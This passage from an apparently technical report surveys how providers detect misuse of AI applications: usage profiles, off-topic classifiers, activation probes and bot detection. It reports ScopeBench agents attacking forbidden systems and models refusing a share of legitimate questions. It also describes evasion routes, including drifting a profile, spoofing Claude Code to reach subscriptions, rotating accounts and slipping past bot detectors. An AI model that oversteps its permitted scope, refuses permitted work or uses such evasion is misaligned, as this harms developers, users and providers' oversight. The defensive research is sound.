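A request for code is 70 times as common in the misuse profile as in the application's own profile, so it scores ln 70, or 4.25. A cooking question scores −2.89, which counts as evidence of ordinary use. If the signature includes other features, their scores are added to the topic score. For example, if long answers made up 10% of the application's traffic and 60% of the misuse, a long answer would add ln 6, or 1.79. But programs tend to be long, so adding the two scores as if topic and length were unrelated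 would count some of the evidence twice. The designers of a signature have to decide whether to account for this dependence.

Misuse can shift the profile until the system no longer detects it. If the system treats the first code request as normal and updates the profile with w = .05, the share for code rises from .01 to .0595, and the second code request scores only 2.47. After 24 code requests in a row, the share reaches .71 and the score falls below zero, which means the system now rates code as more typical of the recipe application than of misuse.

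Cahill and colleagues avoid this by updating cautiously. Calls with negative scores always update the signature, and calls with high scores never do. Small positive scores are ambiguous, so the system updates at random, with a probability that falls as the score rises. In the recipe application, the cooking questions would keep updating the profile, but the code requests would not. However, an honest developer who adds a programming feature will keep setting off alarms until someone at the provider steps in.

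Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested how well their detector works when its record of past honest requests also contains misuse. The detector compares batches of recent requests with that record to find requests intended for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. When the researchers mixed 1% of attack requests into the record, the detector's success with batches containing 5% misuse fell from about 60% to 31%. When they mixed in 5%, it wrongly flagged 63% of entirely honest batches, up from 1%, because clean traffic no longer resembled the contaminated record. Fawcett and Provost could choose accounts with 30 honest days because customers had disputed the fraudulent calls, but a provider will rarely be able to confirm that an application's first month was honest.

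The provider also needs to rethink the weight w for an application. At .05, a request loses half its influence after about 14 more requests. That takes several days for someone who makes a few calls a day, but only about four minutes for an application that handles 5,000 requests a day, so the application's profile would change completely over a morning. To let this application's requests keep half their influence for a week, the provider would have to set w at about .00002.

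### New accounts

A new account has no history, so Cahill and colleagues base its initial signature on those of established, legitimate accounts. They divide those signatures into groups and use the new account's first call or two to choose a starting point. They do this separately for each feature, which allows a huge number of combinations. The system can then compare the account with legitimate customers who began in a similar way. This makes it possible to detect subscription fraud, where the account is fraudulent from the start.

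The method transfers to model accounts, with one serious complication. Code is one of the most common things people ask models to write. If a supposed recipe adviser sends programming requests from the start, a system that assigns starting profiles from early behaviour will treat it as a programming assistant, and the requests will look normal. The provider could instead choose the starting profile from the application's stated purpose. A recipe adviser would then start with a profile based on other recipe advisers, and its first code request would score about as high as in the example above.

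The misuse profile is also harder to define than it was for telephones. A profile in which 70% of requests are for code could describe misuse of a recipe application, but not of a programming assistant. The provider would need different misuse profiles for different kinds of application, and would have fewer known cases to build each one from.

### What could replace call records

A phone company builds its profiles from call records, which list when, where and for how long people talked. A provider has comparable information about each request:

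| In a call record | In model traffic | An innocent reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the call | Number of tokens in the request and the answer | The developer starts attaching documents |
| Time of the call | Time of the request and the gap since the last one | A product launch, or a new overnight job |
| Number called | Topic of the request | A holiday, or something in the news |
| Place of the call | Network address | The developer moves to another data centre |
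| Nothing similar | System prompt | The developer rewrites it |
| Nothing similar | Tools that the application offers the model | The developer adds a feature |

The last two rows are the most promising, because they come from the developer's software and should change only when the developer changes it. A thief who uses the furniture shop's key directly has no particular reason to send the shop's system prompt. But when an end user repurposes the shop's chatbot, every request goes through the shop's server, which adds the system prompt as usual, so the provider would have to rely on topic and length.

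Some of this information is available without reading any text. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a one-year record of 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a platform that runs AI models in *A Year in LLM Serving*. The record contains no prompts, but for each request it gives the user's pseudonym, the model, the start and finish times, and the number of tokens in and out. For the last two months, it also gives the number of "cached" tokens, which the system could reuse because an earlier request had started with the same text.

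Cached tokens might be a weak sign of a stable system prompt, since the system can reuse them when an application opens every request with the same instructions. But Nixon and colleagues found little reuse for most users, and 99% of the reuse came within 15 minutes of the previous request. An application that sends requests infrequently could therefore show no reuse even if it sends the same system prompt every time.

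Providers profile accounts in some way but publish little about it. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that providers mention "behavioral fingerprinting systems" without explaining how these work. The published studies of model traffic come mainly from engineers trying to run their systems more efficiently. *FineServe* (2026), for instance, characterises 1.48 billion requests to 57 models using only metadata. None of these engineering studies labels misuse, so they can show whether traffic is regular but not whether misuse would stand out.

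### Are applications regular?

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the first premise, that legitimate use is regular enough to profile. It breaks down traffic on Alibaba's cloud service for AI models by client, which could be an end user or an application such as a chatbot. For one small general model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Over 48 hours, the largest clients were notably stable in the length of their requests and answers and in how bursty their requests were. Another client, using a model that reads images, sent images of exactly the same size for a whole day.

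This is encouraging for profiling, but two days is short compared with DC-1's 30, and the detailed results cover only a handful of the largest clients. More importantly, only the number of requests did not stay stable. Sudden jumps in volume accounted for most of the savings in Fawcett and Provost's test, so the part of their method that was easiest to run and most successful may work worst on model traffic. A provider would have to rely more on the content and shape of requests.

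The longer record from Nixon and colleagues is more mixed. One heavy user called the same small set of models throughout a 30-day period, while another used only a few models for most of that period and then briefly tried many others. A profile of the second user would probably have triggered an alarm, although Nixon and colleagues suggest the user may simply have had software that chooses a model for each request. Across the platform, the typical answer also shrank over the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, so even a good profile would eventually have become outdated.

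Profiles work best when one person uses one account, because the usage of an application with thousands of users doesn't reflect any one person's habits. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) summarises each player of an online game in 12 numbers, such as how varied the player's choice of characters is. The largest distance it reports between two samples from the same account is 3.293, and the smallest between samples from different accounts is 4.489. This somewhat overstates the separation, because samples from the same account overlapped, which made them more alike. The result still suggests that a person's habits are recognisable after a few dozen matches.

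### Thousands of users behind one account

Total usage can nevertheless be more predictable than any one user's behavior. Suppose the recipe application receives 5,000 requests a day and 1% of them concern code, perhaps from people who want a table of ingredients for their website. That is about 50 code requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the users act independently. One person who sends another 50 would push the count about seven standard deviations above average, which DC-1's second type of monitor would detect immediately.

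Individual scores would be much less helpful. An honest code request scores 4.25, the same as a misuser's, and the application produces 50 honest ones every day. Averaging all the scores does not help either. Given the invented shares above, ordinary traffic averages −2.54 per request and misuse averages 3.27, so misuse would have to make up about 44% of requests before the average rose above zero. Cahill and colleagues average only the calls that score above some threshold, which works for a phone whose owner seldom makes such calls. For a busy application, the provider has to count the high scores and compare the count with its usual level.

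How well the counting works depends on whether users act independently. Khilar (2026) points out in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that ordinary users often do similar things at the same time, as when a homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems. A popular video about building a recipe website could have the same effect on the recipe application. If the honest count typically varied by 30 a day rather than 7, the extra 50 requests would score only 1.7, and the provider would see days like that fairly often. The provider can tell which figure is closer only from the application's own history.

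Counting code requests also works only if someone thought in advance to look for code. Liu and colleagues' detector avoids this limitation by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then testing whether a batch as a whole differs from past honest traffic. The researchers set the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, so they needed no examples of misuse. In batches of 1,500 requests, the detector found misuse 59% of the time when misuse made up 5% of the batch, 93.7% at 10%, and 100% at 25%. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches.

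These results are encouraging for detecting large-scale misuse. Several of the tests also resembled narrow applications, because the legitimate requests all came from one source, such as a collection of film reviews. But 5% of the recipe application's traffic would be 250 requests a day, and most people who use an application like this for homework will send far fewer. Misuse is also harder to detect in smaller batches. In a separate test with 5% misuse, the detection rate fell from 74.4% with 1,500 requests to 1.2% with 100. A provider can therefore detect a heavy user of a busy application, or a moderate user of a quiet one if it waits to collect a large batch, but light misuse of a busy application will usually go undetected.

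The developer can keep a separate profile for each visitor or session. It would then only need to notice one visitor who had asked for nothing but code, rather than find 50 code requests among 5,000. Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for sudden shifts in a session's apparent purpose, and for repeated, slightly altered versions of a request that the application has already refused. Someone who switches from asking about soup to asking for software in the middle of a conversation would stand out. Someone who asks for software from the first message shows no shift, but the developer can still compare that session with the application's other sessions, much as Cahill and colleagues compare a new telephone customer with established ones. The provider can do the same only if the developer attaches an identifier for each end user or session, or if the provider can tell from the requests which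 ones belong together.

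## Use outside an application's stated purpose

A usage profile helps a provider judge whether a request is unusual for an account. The provider may also want to know whether the request is off topic for the application, and whether it is harmful. These are separate questions, and a request can raise any one of them without the other two:

| Request | Off topic? | Unusual? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
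| An algebra exercise, sent to a furniture shop's support chat that pupils have used for homework since it opened | Yes | No | No |
| A hotel chain's question to the same chat about 300 late deliveries at once | No | Yes | No |
| An email asking a bank's customers to confirm their details, requested by an impostor from a marketing application that banks use every day | No | No | Yes |

Each question also requires different evidence. Zhang and colleagues propose finding unusual requests by measuring how far a request's meaning is from that of past harmless requests. The algebra exercise would pass this check because the account has received many like it. A provider can find off-topic requests only with a description of the application, and harmful ones only with a policy on what counts as harm. The bank email is the most serious of the three examples, but a test of purpose would not flag it.

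### From a description to a test

The provider first needs a statement of what the application is for. The developer may have written one at registration. Otherwise, the provider can use the system prompt if it has access to it. A prompt that limits the shop's assistant to orders, deliveries and returns comes close to defining "on topic".

The next step is to compare each request with that statement. The simplest method is to measure text similarity. Software turns both texts into numbers, as Liu and colleagues' detector does, and flags requests that are too far from the prompt. Another method is to train a classifier on pairs of prompts and requests labelled on topic or off topic. A provider can also ask a language model whether the request fits the prompt.

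Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, compared these methods for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate more than two million pairs, half of them off topic, because a developer has no real requests to learn from before launch. The table gives results for 17,201 pairs kept out of training.

| Method | Off-topic requests caught | Precision |
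|---|---|---|
| Text similarity to the system prompt | 42% | 97% |
| Text similarity to six labelled examples | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to label each request | 99% | 95% |
| Best classifier trained on the pairs | 99% | 99% |

Text similarity did badly partly because of the threshold the researchers chose. A looser one would have caught more off-topic requests but raised more false alarms. Similarity is also a poor measure of whether a request fits the application's purpose. For example, a request for a comic poem about a late sofa is close in meaning to the furniture shop's prompt but isn't a customer support request.

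The trained classifier needs little computing power. On one modest graphics processor, it checked about 1,900 pairs a minute, so it could check 5,000 requests in less than three minutes. The agency has used off-topic filters internally since September 2024.

The 99% figures are probably too high for real traffic, because they come from requests that a model made up. Chua and colleagues warn that real use might differ significantly. Their experiments were also mainly in English and did not cover conversations with several turns, where a customer's message, such as "And in oak?", can be on topic only in light of the previous one.

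### Adding up over an account

Even a classifier this accurate is unreliable on a single request. Its precision was high because half of the test requests were off topic, and the results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the on-topic requests. Suppose a recipe application receives 5,000 requests a day, of which 50 are normally off topic. The classifier would catch nearly all of the 50 and wrongly flag about 50 others, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

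The daily total is more useful. An ordinary day would produce about 99 flags, with a standard deviation of about 10 if users act independently. One person who sent another 50 off-topic requests would raise the total by five standard deviations. With text similarity, the same person would add only 21 flags to a usual total of about 85. That rise, a little over two standard deviations, would happen by chance roughly once every three months.

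Providers already add up evidence of harm in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company warned, suspended or banned users who repeatedly sent content that broke its policies, and investigated anomalies in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. If a provider applied a rule on repeated violations to a wrapper application without further checks, it could suspend the developer for what a few of the application's users had typed.

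### Language models as judges of scope

The model that answers the requests can also act as the judge, by refusing whatever its system prompt rules out. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works with 21 narrow assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. They gave each assistant 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a collection of exam questions. They also had another model rewrite the exam questions to look on topic while still asking for the same information. These are some of the English results:

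| Model | Accepted on-topic questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All of these models now have successors, but the two best show that keeping to an application's purpose was already feasible in 2025. The cheaper models are more worrying because a developer is likely to choose one for a simple support chat. GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model related to the one behind Vercel's chatbot, refused only 7.9% of the plain off-topic questions.

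Once Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, had accepted a disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53%. This makes misuse harder to prevent but may make it slightly easier to detect, because someone who gets through once can carry on in the same session, and a long run of off-topic answers is easier to notice than a single one.

Lei and colleagues found that adding a reminder of the system prompt after the user's message raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%. The same reminder also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate for legitimate questions from 3% to 43%. A developer might reasonably prefer to accept some off-topic use to avoid refusing legitimate questions.

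The boundaries in this test were unusually clear. Each system prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do, with examples, and the researchers kept an on-topic question only if all three human reviewers agreed on it. This probably excluded borderline questions, such as a customer asking for the diagonal of a doorway.

A provider could use a separate model as the judge, but that model would have to read text written by the people it is judging, some of whom want to mislead it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that such judges have significant vulnerabilities, including to deliberate manipulation.

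An application can stay on topic and still be used outside its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests AI agents that look for security weaknesses under written rules about which systems they may touch. When the only way to reach the goal was to break the rules, the agents did so in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. The researchers found 331 more violations in runs where the agent never submitted a result, which would be missed by checking only whether the agent completed the task. Attacking a forbidden server is as much on topic for a security tool as attacking a permitted one, so a provider could tell them apart only if it had the list of permitted systems.

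### What custom GPTs were for

In *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues studied stated purposes on a much larger scale. They looked at OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with a system prompt, files and tools and publish in OpenAI's store. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, they searched the store for 10,000 common English words. They collected details of 755,297 GPTs in total.

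The researchers identified misuse from what builders had written for their GPTs, not from how the GPTs behaved. GPT-4o mini scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against 11 kinds of forbidden use, such as fraud and malware. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 3,166 GPTs whose scores passed a threshold. They kept the 2,051 that both considered misuse, or about one in 370 of the whole collection.

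The review therefore found that about a third of the model's list was wrong, including GPTs for detecting scams and GPTs that ran fictional games. Text similarity did no better than chance on a sample that was about half misuse, because a tool to "detect AI-generated fake news" is close in meaning to one that generates it.

The amount of misuse the model missed is harder to estimate. The researchers checked 120 GPTs that it had passed and found no misuse, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%, or nearly 19,000 GPTs. A search for "jailbreak" among the GPTs the model had passed turned up four cases.

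Shen and colleagues observed behaviour only for 1,314 GPTs that they had already classed as misused. OpenAI limited each of their four accounts to 40 messages every three hours, and the researchers estimated that sending even one message to every GPT would take four to six years. Many of the GPTs they tried did not do what their builders advertised. In conversations without tools, GPTs for fraud answered 59% of their own suggested questions, and those for hate speech answered 46%.

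The method can find builders who openly advertise a forbidden purpose, but not a GPT with an innocent description and a harmful use. The researchers therefore also looked for hidden intentions by checking the web addresses that builders had linked to their profiles. They found 446 GPTs connected to 50 domains that at least four security companies considered malicious. One builder had made 21 GPTs on subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency, with a link that redirected visitors to a suspected phishing site. Even a perfect test of whether the conversations were on topic might have found nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the link.

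Someone has to check applications for forbidden purposes even when builders state them openly. Many misused GPTs stayed in OpenAI's store for months before researchers reported them, although OpenAI could see more than the researchers, who had no access to the system prompts or to other people's conversations. The researchers sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs in September 2024, and two weeks later 1,316 were gone.

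### Detecting harm without a purpose

A provider can also look for harmful requests without knowing what an application is for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a small classifier that Reflection AI built to detect the use of its model for cyberattacks. The probe reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. After each token, the probe updates a harm score that takes the earlier conversation into account. This adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. In a test with 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics processor for the probe, the model's output fell by only 0.6%.

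To test the probe, the researchers divided long sessions with AI agents into chunks, each containing a separate request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in an earlier validation set. In the final test, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign sessions, which would be a heavy burden for a provider with many honest customers.

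The comparison somewhat favours the probe. The labels came from a slower procedure in which a language model answered a series of questions about each chunk. The probe was trained on more than a million of these labels, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. The test also left out chunks that the labelling procedure could not settle, which were presumably among the hardest.

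On a separate set of isolated requests, the probe's lead over Kimi K3 nearly disappeared. The probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests, compared with 75.5% for Kimi K3, but it also wrongly flagged 5.7% of benign requests, compared with 2.9%. Alfano and colleagues note that other developers often use a probe first and then have a language model check what it flags. These results suggest that using both is still sensible, at least for short exchanges.

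The probe is not designed to detect when an application is used outside its stated purpose. At the same setting, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, which is good performance for a harm detector. But if those sessions had come through the furniture shop's support chat, all of them would have been outside the application's purpose, and the probe would have missed more than 99%.

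The probe can sometimes detect misuse despite an innocent explanation. In one test session, a user described destroying billing records as routine offboarding, and the probe flagged the request while Kimi K3 did not. The probe is less likely to help with the security tool, where an attack can look exactly like an authorised test. A harmful task split into harmless parts is also hard to detect for any classifier that sees one conversation at a time.

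Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that can detect whatever a written description specifies. If that works, a provider might be able to use an application's stated purpose as the description. For now, testing whether use fits that purpose and testing whether it is harmful require separate tools.

### Vague and false purposes

The second premise of the argument for borrowing fraud methods is that misuse looks different from legitimate use. Comparing use with an application's stated purpose can reveal a difference only if that purpose rules something out. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off topic" means little for an application whose system prompt is "Chat about anything". The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" rules out hardly anything more.

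*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) treats unclear boundaries as a security risk in themselves and evaluates 199 popular applications on four platforms for this risk. However, vagueness is only weak evidence of bad intent. In Shen and colleagues' data, 49% of misused GPTs and 42% of normal ones had no category or were listed under "Other". Honest developers have good reason to keep a prompt broad, since a strict one may lead the application to refuse customers' reasonable questions.

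The premise is most convincing when an honest developer has written a narrow prompt and a stranger ignores it, for example by sending programming requests to the furniture shop's chat. Even a mediocre classifier should detect such requests if there are enough of them.

Misuse is much harder to detect when the developer is dishonest, because the developer writes the system prompt that states the application's purpose. A narrow false purpose is difficult to keep up, as the prompt also steers the model. If the prompt allows only recipes, a model that follows it well will refuse to write phishing emails. Dishonest developers therefore have most reason to claim a broad purpose such as business writing, which covers most of what a phishing service needs, and the test is weakest against broad purposes.

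A thief who has the recipe application's key can replace the prompt attached to each request. If the provider takes the application's purpose from that prompt, programming requests sent with a programming prompt will look on topic. The provider should instead compare the requests with the purpose on file or with the prompt the account usually sends. A mismatch would be a good reason to investigate, but the start-up that switched from recipes to restaurant websites would also produce one.

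## Scripted access

Scripted access means using a program to send requests through a channel that its owner meant for people to use. The channel matters because automation alone doesn't prove misuse. Every request that reaches a model through an API comes from software, including the furniture shop's legitimate requests. But the shop put its chat window on a web page for customers to type into. A program that sends 500 questions through that window is using it in a way the shop never offered, even if every question is about furniture.

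Chat windows are becoming a less clear case because a customer may now ask an AI agent to find out when a sofa will arrive. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) note that many web services now accept agents as legitimate users. They propose a reversed CAPTCHA that would admit agents and keep out simple scripts by asking questions about a long passage of text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4%. Passing such a test shows that a model took part, but not that the shop agreed to the use.

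The developer or provider therefore has to determine whether it offered this channel for automated use. Written terms sometimes specify this. According to Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page, subscribers sign in to their accounts for ordinary use of Anthropic's own applications, while developers who build products with its Claude models use API keys. The same request can be acceptable through one of these connections and breach the terms through the other.

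### The freeloading study

The largest study of scripted access is the study of freeloading that Hou and colleagues published in November 2026. To count as freeloading, a project had to do three things:

1. Obtain free use of a model through a product's website or dedicated program.
2. Offer an API of its own.
3. Connect the two, so that a request to its API reached the product and the product's answer came back.

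The researchers call each such connection an inference path, and one project can contain many. They excluded authorised repackaging.

They began with 100 repositories (online folders of code) they found by hand. Two researchers labelled 30 together to settle the rules, then each labelled the other 70 separately. Their agreement on those 70 was 0.919, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Of the 100 repositories, 76 qualified.

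The researchers then ran 24 searches on GitHub and removed duplicates, tutorials and lists of links, which left 5,032 candidates. Of these, 1,216 offered an API in one of three common formats. OpenAI's coding agent Codex traced the code and found that 767 of them passed requests to a model and returned its answers. In 510 cases, the product's documentation confirmed that the access was free. People reviewed all 510 and rejected three. After adding the first 76 and removing duplicates, the researchers had 513 projects with 1,588 inference paths to 64 services.

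The labelling looks reliable, but the collection is incomplete. The researchers checked 100 of the repositories they had excluded and found two that belonged. At that rate, they would have missed about 90 of the roughly 4,500 they excluded, although the small sample makes this estimate imprecise. They also could not find private projects, projects outside GitHub, or projects whose descriptions used unfamiliar words.

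Developers created 477 of the 513 repositories, or 93.0%, in 2026. The monthly number rose from 41 in July to 91 in September, and was 84 in October. Freeloading projects are clearly multiplying, but these figures probably overstate how much new work is going into them. In 283 repositories, some of the code was older than the repository itself, which suggests that it was copied or moved from elsewhere. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of creation, 110 had no further changes. The median project had one star, while the ten most popular had 89.0% of all stars. The search also missed projects that their owners had already deleted, which makes the collection look more recent than it should.

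More importantly, the study counts only code, so it shows that people can easily obtain tools for freeloading, but not how many requests those tools send or how much they cost providers.

### How the projects get access

Projects imitated the requests that the product's own page or program would send, without running either, on 1,322 paths (83.2%). They operated the real web page through a browser on another 228 paths and passed requests through the product's real program on 38. Projects rotated accounts on 304 paths (19.1%), choosing among several accounts so that they could draw on each one's free allowance.

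Nearly all the services had rules against some part of this. Hou and colleagues found terms for 62 of the 64 services, and 58 of those explicitly prohibited at least one of five practices. The table also counts services that restrict a practice only under certain conditions.

| Practice | Services that prohibit or restrict it, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 57 |
| Providing the service to others | 50 |
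| Getting around usage limits | 49 |
| Sharing an account | 48 |
| Using several accounts, or claiming free allowances repeatedly | 35 |

Evidence of automation is therefore worth much more on these products than on an API account.

Hou and colleagues advise providers to check whether a user is entitled to free access at the point where the model receives the request. They also recommend limiting the reuse of sign-in credentials, watching for coordinated use of free allowances across accounts, and addressing these practices explicitly in the terms. The suggestions are sensible, but the researchers did not test them, so the study gives no detection or false positive rates. They reported the projects to GitHub and notified the 64 services.

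### What a website can observe

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) looks for traces of automation in the timing of requests, how a client sets up an encrypted connection, the technical details it sends with each request, and behaviour inside the browser. A website can observe all four if its page records what visitors do.

Timing is the easiest to collect. Xu and Li compared 12 people with simple bots and AI agents on a test shopping site, over 720 visits. These are the medians for each group:

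| | People | Bots | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between requests | 0.59 seconds | 0.40 seconds | 3.22 seconds |
| Length of visit, from first request to last | 39 seconds | 4 seconds | 44 seconds |

Flagging only very short visits would catch the bots but miss the agents, whose visits lasted about as long as people's. Xu and Li also consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter. Encrypted connections did not distinguish the groups well either, because those from ordinary Chrome looked the same as those from several of the automated clients.

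When Xu and Li combined 40 measurements of the browser and the visitor's behaviour, four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. The classifiers sometimes confused bots with agents, but never confused either with people. The result is promising, but the test included only 24 human visits, by four people.

Interface events are records of what happens on the page, such as mouse movements, key presses and scrolling. Their absence may be a better signal than their timing. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. They first tried four detectors that could only label a session "human" or "bot". Three labelled 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth labelled them all as bots.

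Detectors with a third category, "agent", caught every agent session in all 30 runs. They still caught them all when the agents' mouse movements came from recordings of real people, because Playwright did not produce the full stream of events that a physical mouse does. Measuring how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied, along with basic facts about the browser, was enough to catch every agent.

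The perfect score applies to one automation tool under laboratory conditions. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read pages. Choudhary and colleagues got the same result after removing the measurements most closely tied to the task, which makes it less likely that the detector had only learned to recognise CAPTCHAs. They did not test programs that simulate a mouse or keyboard at the operating-system level.

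Missing mouse and keyboard events should be even more obvious in most of the freeloading that Hou and colleagues describe, because on 83.2% of paths no product page is open to record them. A product's developer could check for these events before each message, but would have to allow for honest visitors whose browsers block the recording script.

### Bot detection in practice

Commercial bot detectors do worse than these laboratory classifiers. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic visits and sent it to a site with two detectors. On average, 52.93% got past DataDome and 44.56% got past BotD. Checking for contradictions in what each browser reported about itself cut these shares by 45–48%, so roughly a quarter of the requests would still have got through. The check also wrongly flagged about 3% of real users.

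Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested seven AI browsing agents and 56 students on a site built for the purpose. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the agents, while the researchers' own classifier caught all seven, mainly from differences in typing, scrolling and mouse use. The comparison favours their classifier because it was trained on the same seven agents. Some of the differences would also be ambiguous in a support chat. For example, some agents pasted text instead of typing it, but customers may also paste text such as order numbers.

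A site may also load a detector without acting on its results. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly counted sites that load detection scripts, without checking whether those sites blocked anyone.

There is less evidence about people using language models than about people using shopping sites. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied Crucible, a platform where security researchers practise attacks on language models. Crucible offers both a chat page and an API, and supplies sample code for automation, so users are allowed to run scripts. Mulla and colleagues divided each user's attempts at a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes.

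Sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, were labelled as automated, and those with ten or fewer requests as manual. These rules settled 7,603 of the 19,823 sessions. The rest went to a trained classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, the variety of network addresses and the regularity of timing. Two language models then assessed the sessions that the classifier flagged as suspicious.

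Claude 3.7 judged 580 sessions to be automated, and GPT-4o judged 881 to be. Mulla and colleagues say they counted a session as automated if either model did, but their final total of 868 is hard to reconcile with that rule because it is lower than GPT-4o's count alone. They acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. Even with complete logs and the text of every request, they could not confidently tell which sessions were automated.

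### Which signals survive a server

Most of these signals never reach the provider when a developer's server forwards the requests.

| Signal | What the developer can see | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Timing between requests | Each visitor's rhythm | All visitors' requests mixed together |
| Session length | Start, end and number of messages | Number of turns, if the server resends the conversation |
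| Repeated templates | Repetition in each visitor's messages | The same text, along with the application's own template |
| Interface events | Yes, if the page records them | No |
| Browser and connection details | The visitor's | The server's |
| Client attestation | Yes, if the application requires it | Only what the developer passes on |

Suppose a script sends the furniture shop one question exactly every minute. The shop could easily spot the regular timing in its log. In the provider's log, three or four other customers' requests would fall between each pair, hiding the pattern unless the provider could first pick out the script's requests by their content. Crucible's limit of 40 requests a minute would not help either, because an application with 50,000 requests a day averages 35 a minute and would often pass 40 without a script.

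Bursts of requests are also ambiguous. Xiang and colleagues found that model traffic was often bursty, and suggest that bursts are less common when people chat with role-playing characters than when software submits requests in batches. But an honest developer's overnight job would also send requests in batches. Nixon and colleagues had the same problem with accounts that sent many requests to many models. They write that these could be automated applications, proxy services or agents, but they cannot tell which from their data.

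Repeated templates are more promising because the provider receives the text itself. It has to set aside the application's system prompt first, and can then check whether many of the remaining messages begin with the same long instructions. Hou and colleagues found that half the freeloading paths rebuilt prompts or conversation history to fit the product, and that 210 had the model write its answers in a format that other software could read as commands. If someone did this through the shop's chat window, the instructions would probably appear in the customer's message, and few real customers would begin a message with long instructions on how to edit files.

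Reuse of cached text is a weaker substitute for reading the messages. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either almost none of their opening text or almost all of it. Heavy reuse could come from a script repeating a template, but it also occurs in long conversations, because each new request includes the earlier turns.

A provider can record much more when it runs the chat page itself. OpenAI both provides the model and operates the application on ChatGPT's website, so it can record everything in the developer's column. Methods that work against freeloading on a provider's own product may therefore be unavailable for a developer's application that uses the same model.

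### Client attestation

Client attestation gives a server evidence it can check that a request comes from a particular program or operator. A name sent by the program itself does not count, because any other program can send the same name. Hou and colleagues found 287 paths on which a project adapted the client identity or related details it sent.

A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. In a system called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. This would help the furniture shop recognise a well-known shopping assistant. But Xu and Li point out that the signature identifies the operator, not whether an agent or a simple script produced the request. Wang and colleagues note that the system is also voluntary, so the shop can infer little about a visitor from a missing signature.

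A provider could also require proof that each request comes from its own unmodified program. This might stop direct imitation, which accounts for most of the paths in the freeloading study. It would do less to stop the other 266 paths, which already use the genuine web page or program, because the proof would confirm that the right software sent the request but not that a person was operating it.

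Attestation is of little use for API traffic, where the expected client is the developer's server and the key already identifies the account. Only the developer can ask the visitor's browser for attestation. The developer could forward the result with each request, but the provider would have to trust the developer to report it honestly.

### Coding tools on consumer subscriptions

In 2026, providers and their paying customers disagreed about which automation was acceptable. The dispute concerned harnesses, which are programs that run a model repeatedly, give it files and tools, and feed the results back to it. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programming. OpenCode, which Chipotlai Max was meant to connect to a restaurant's chatbot, is an independent alternative.

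Claude subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, while API customers pay by the token. VentureBeat reported that OpenCode let people use their Claude subscriptions by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. On 9 January, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), subscribers found that OpenCode and other outside tools had stopped connecting. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against tools imitating Claude Code. Some customers also lost their accounts for triggering abuse filters, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

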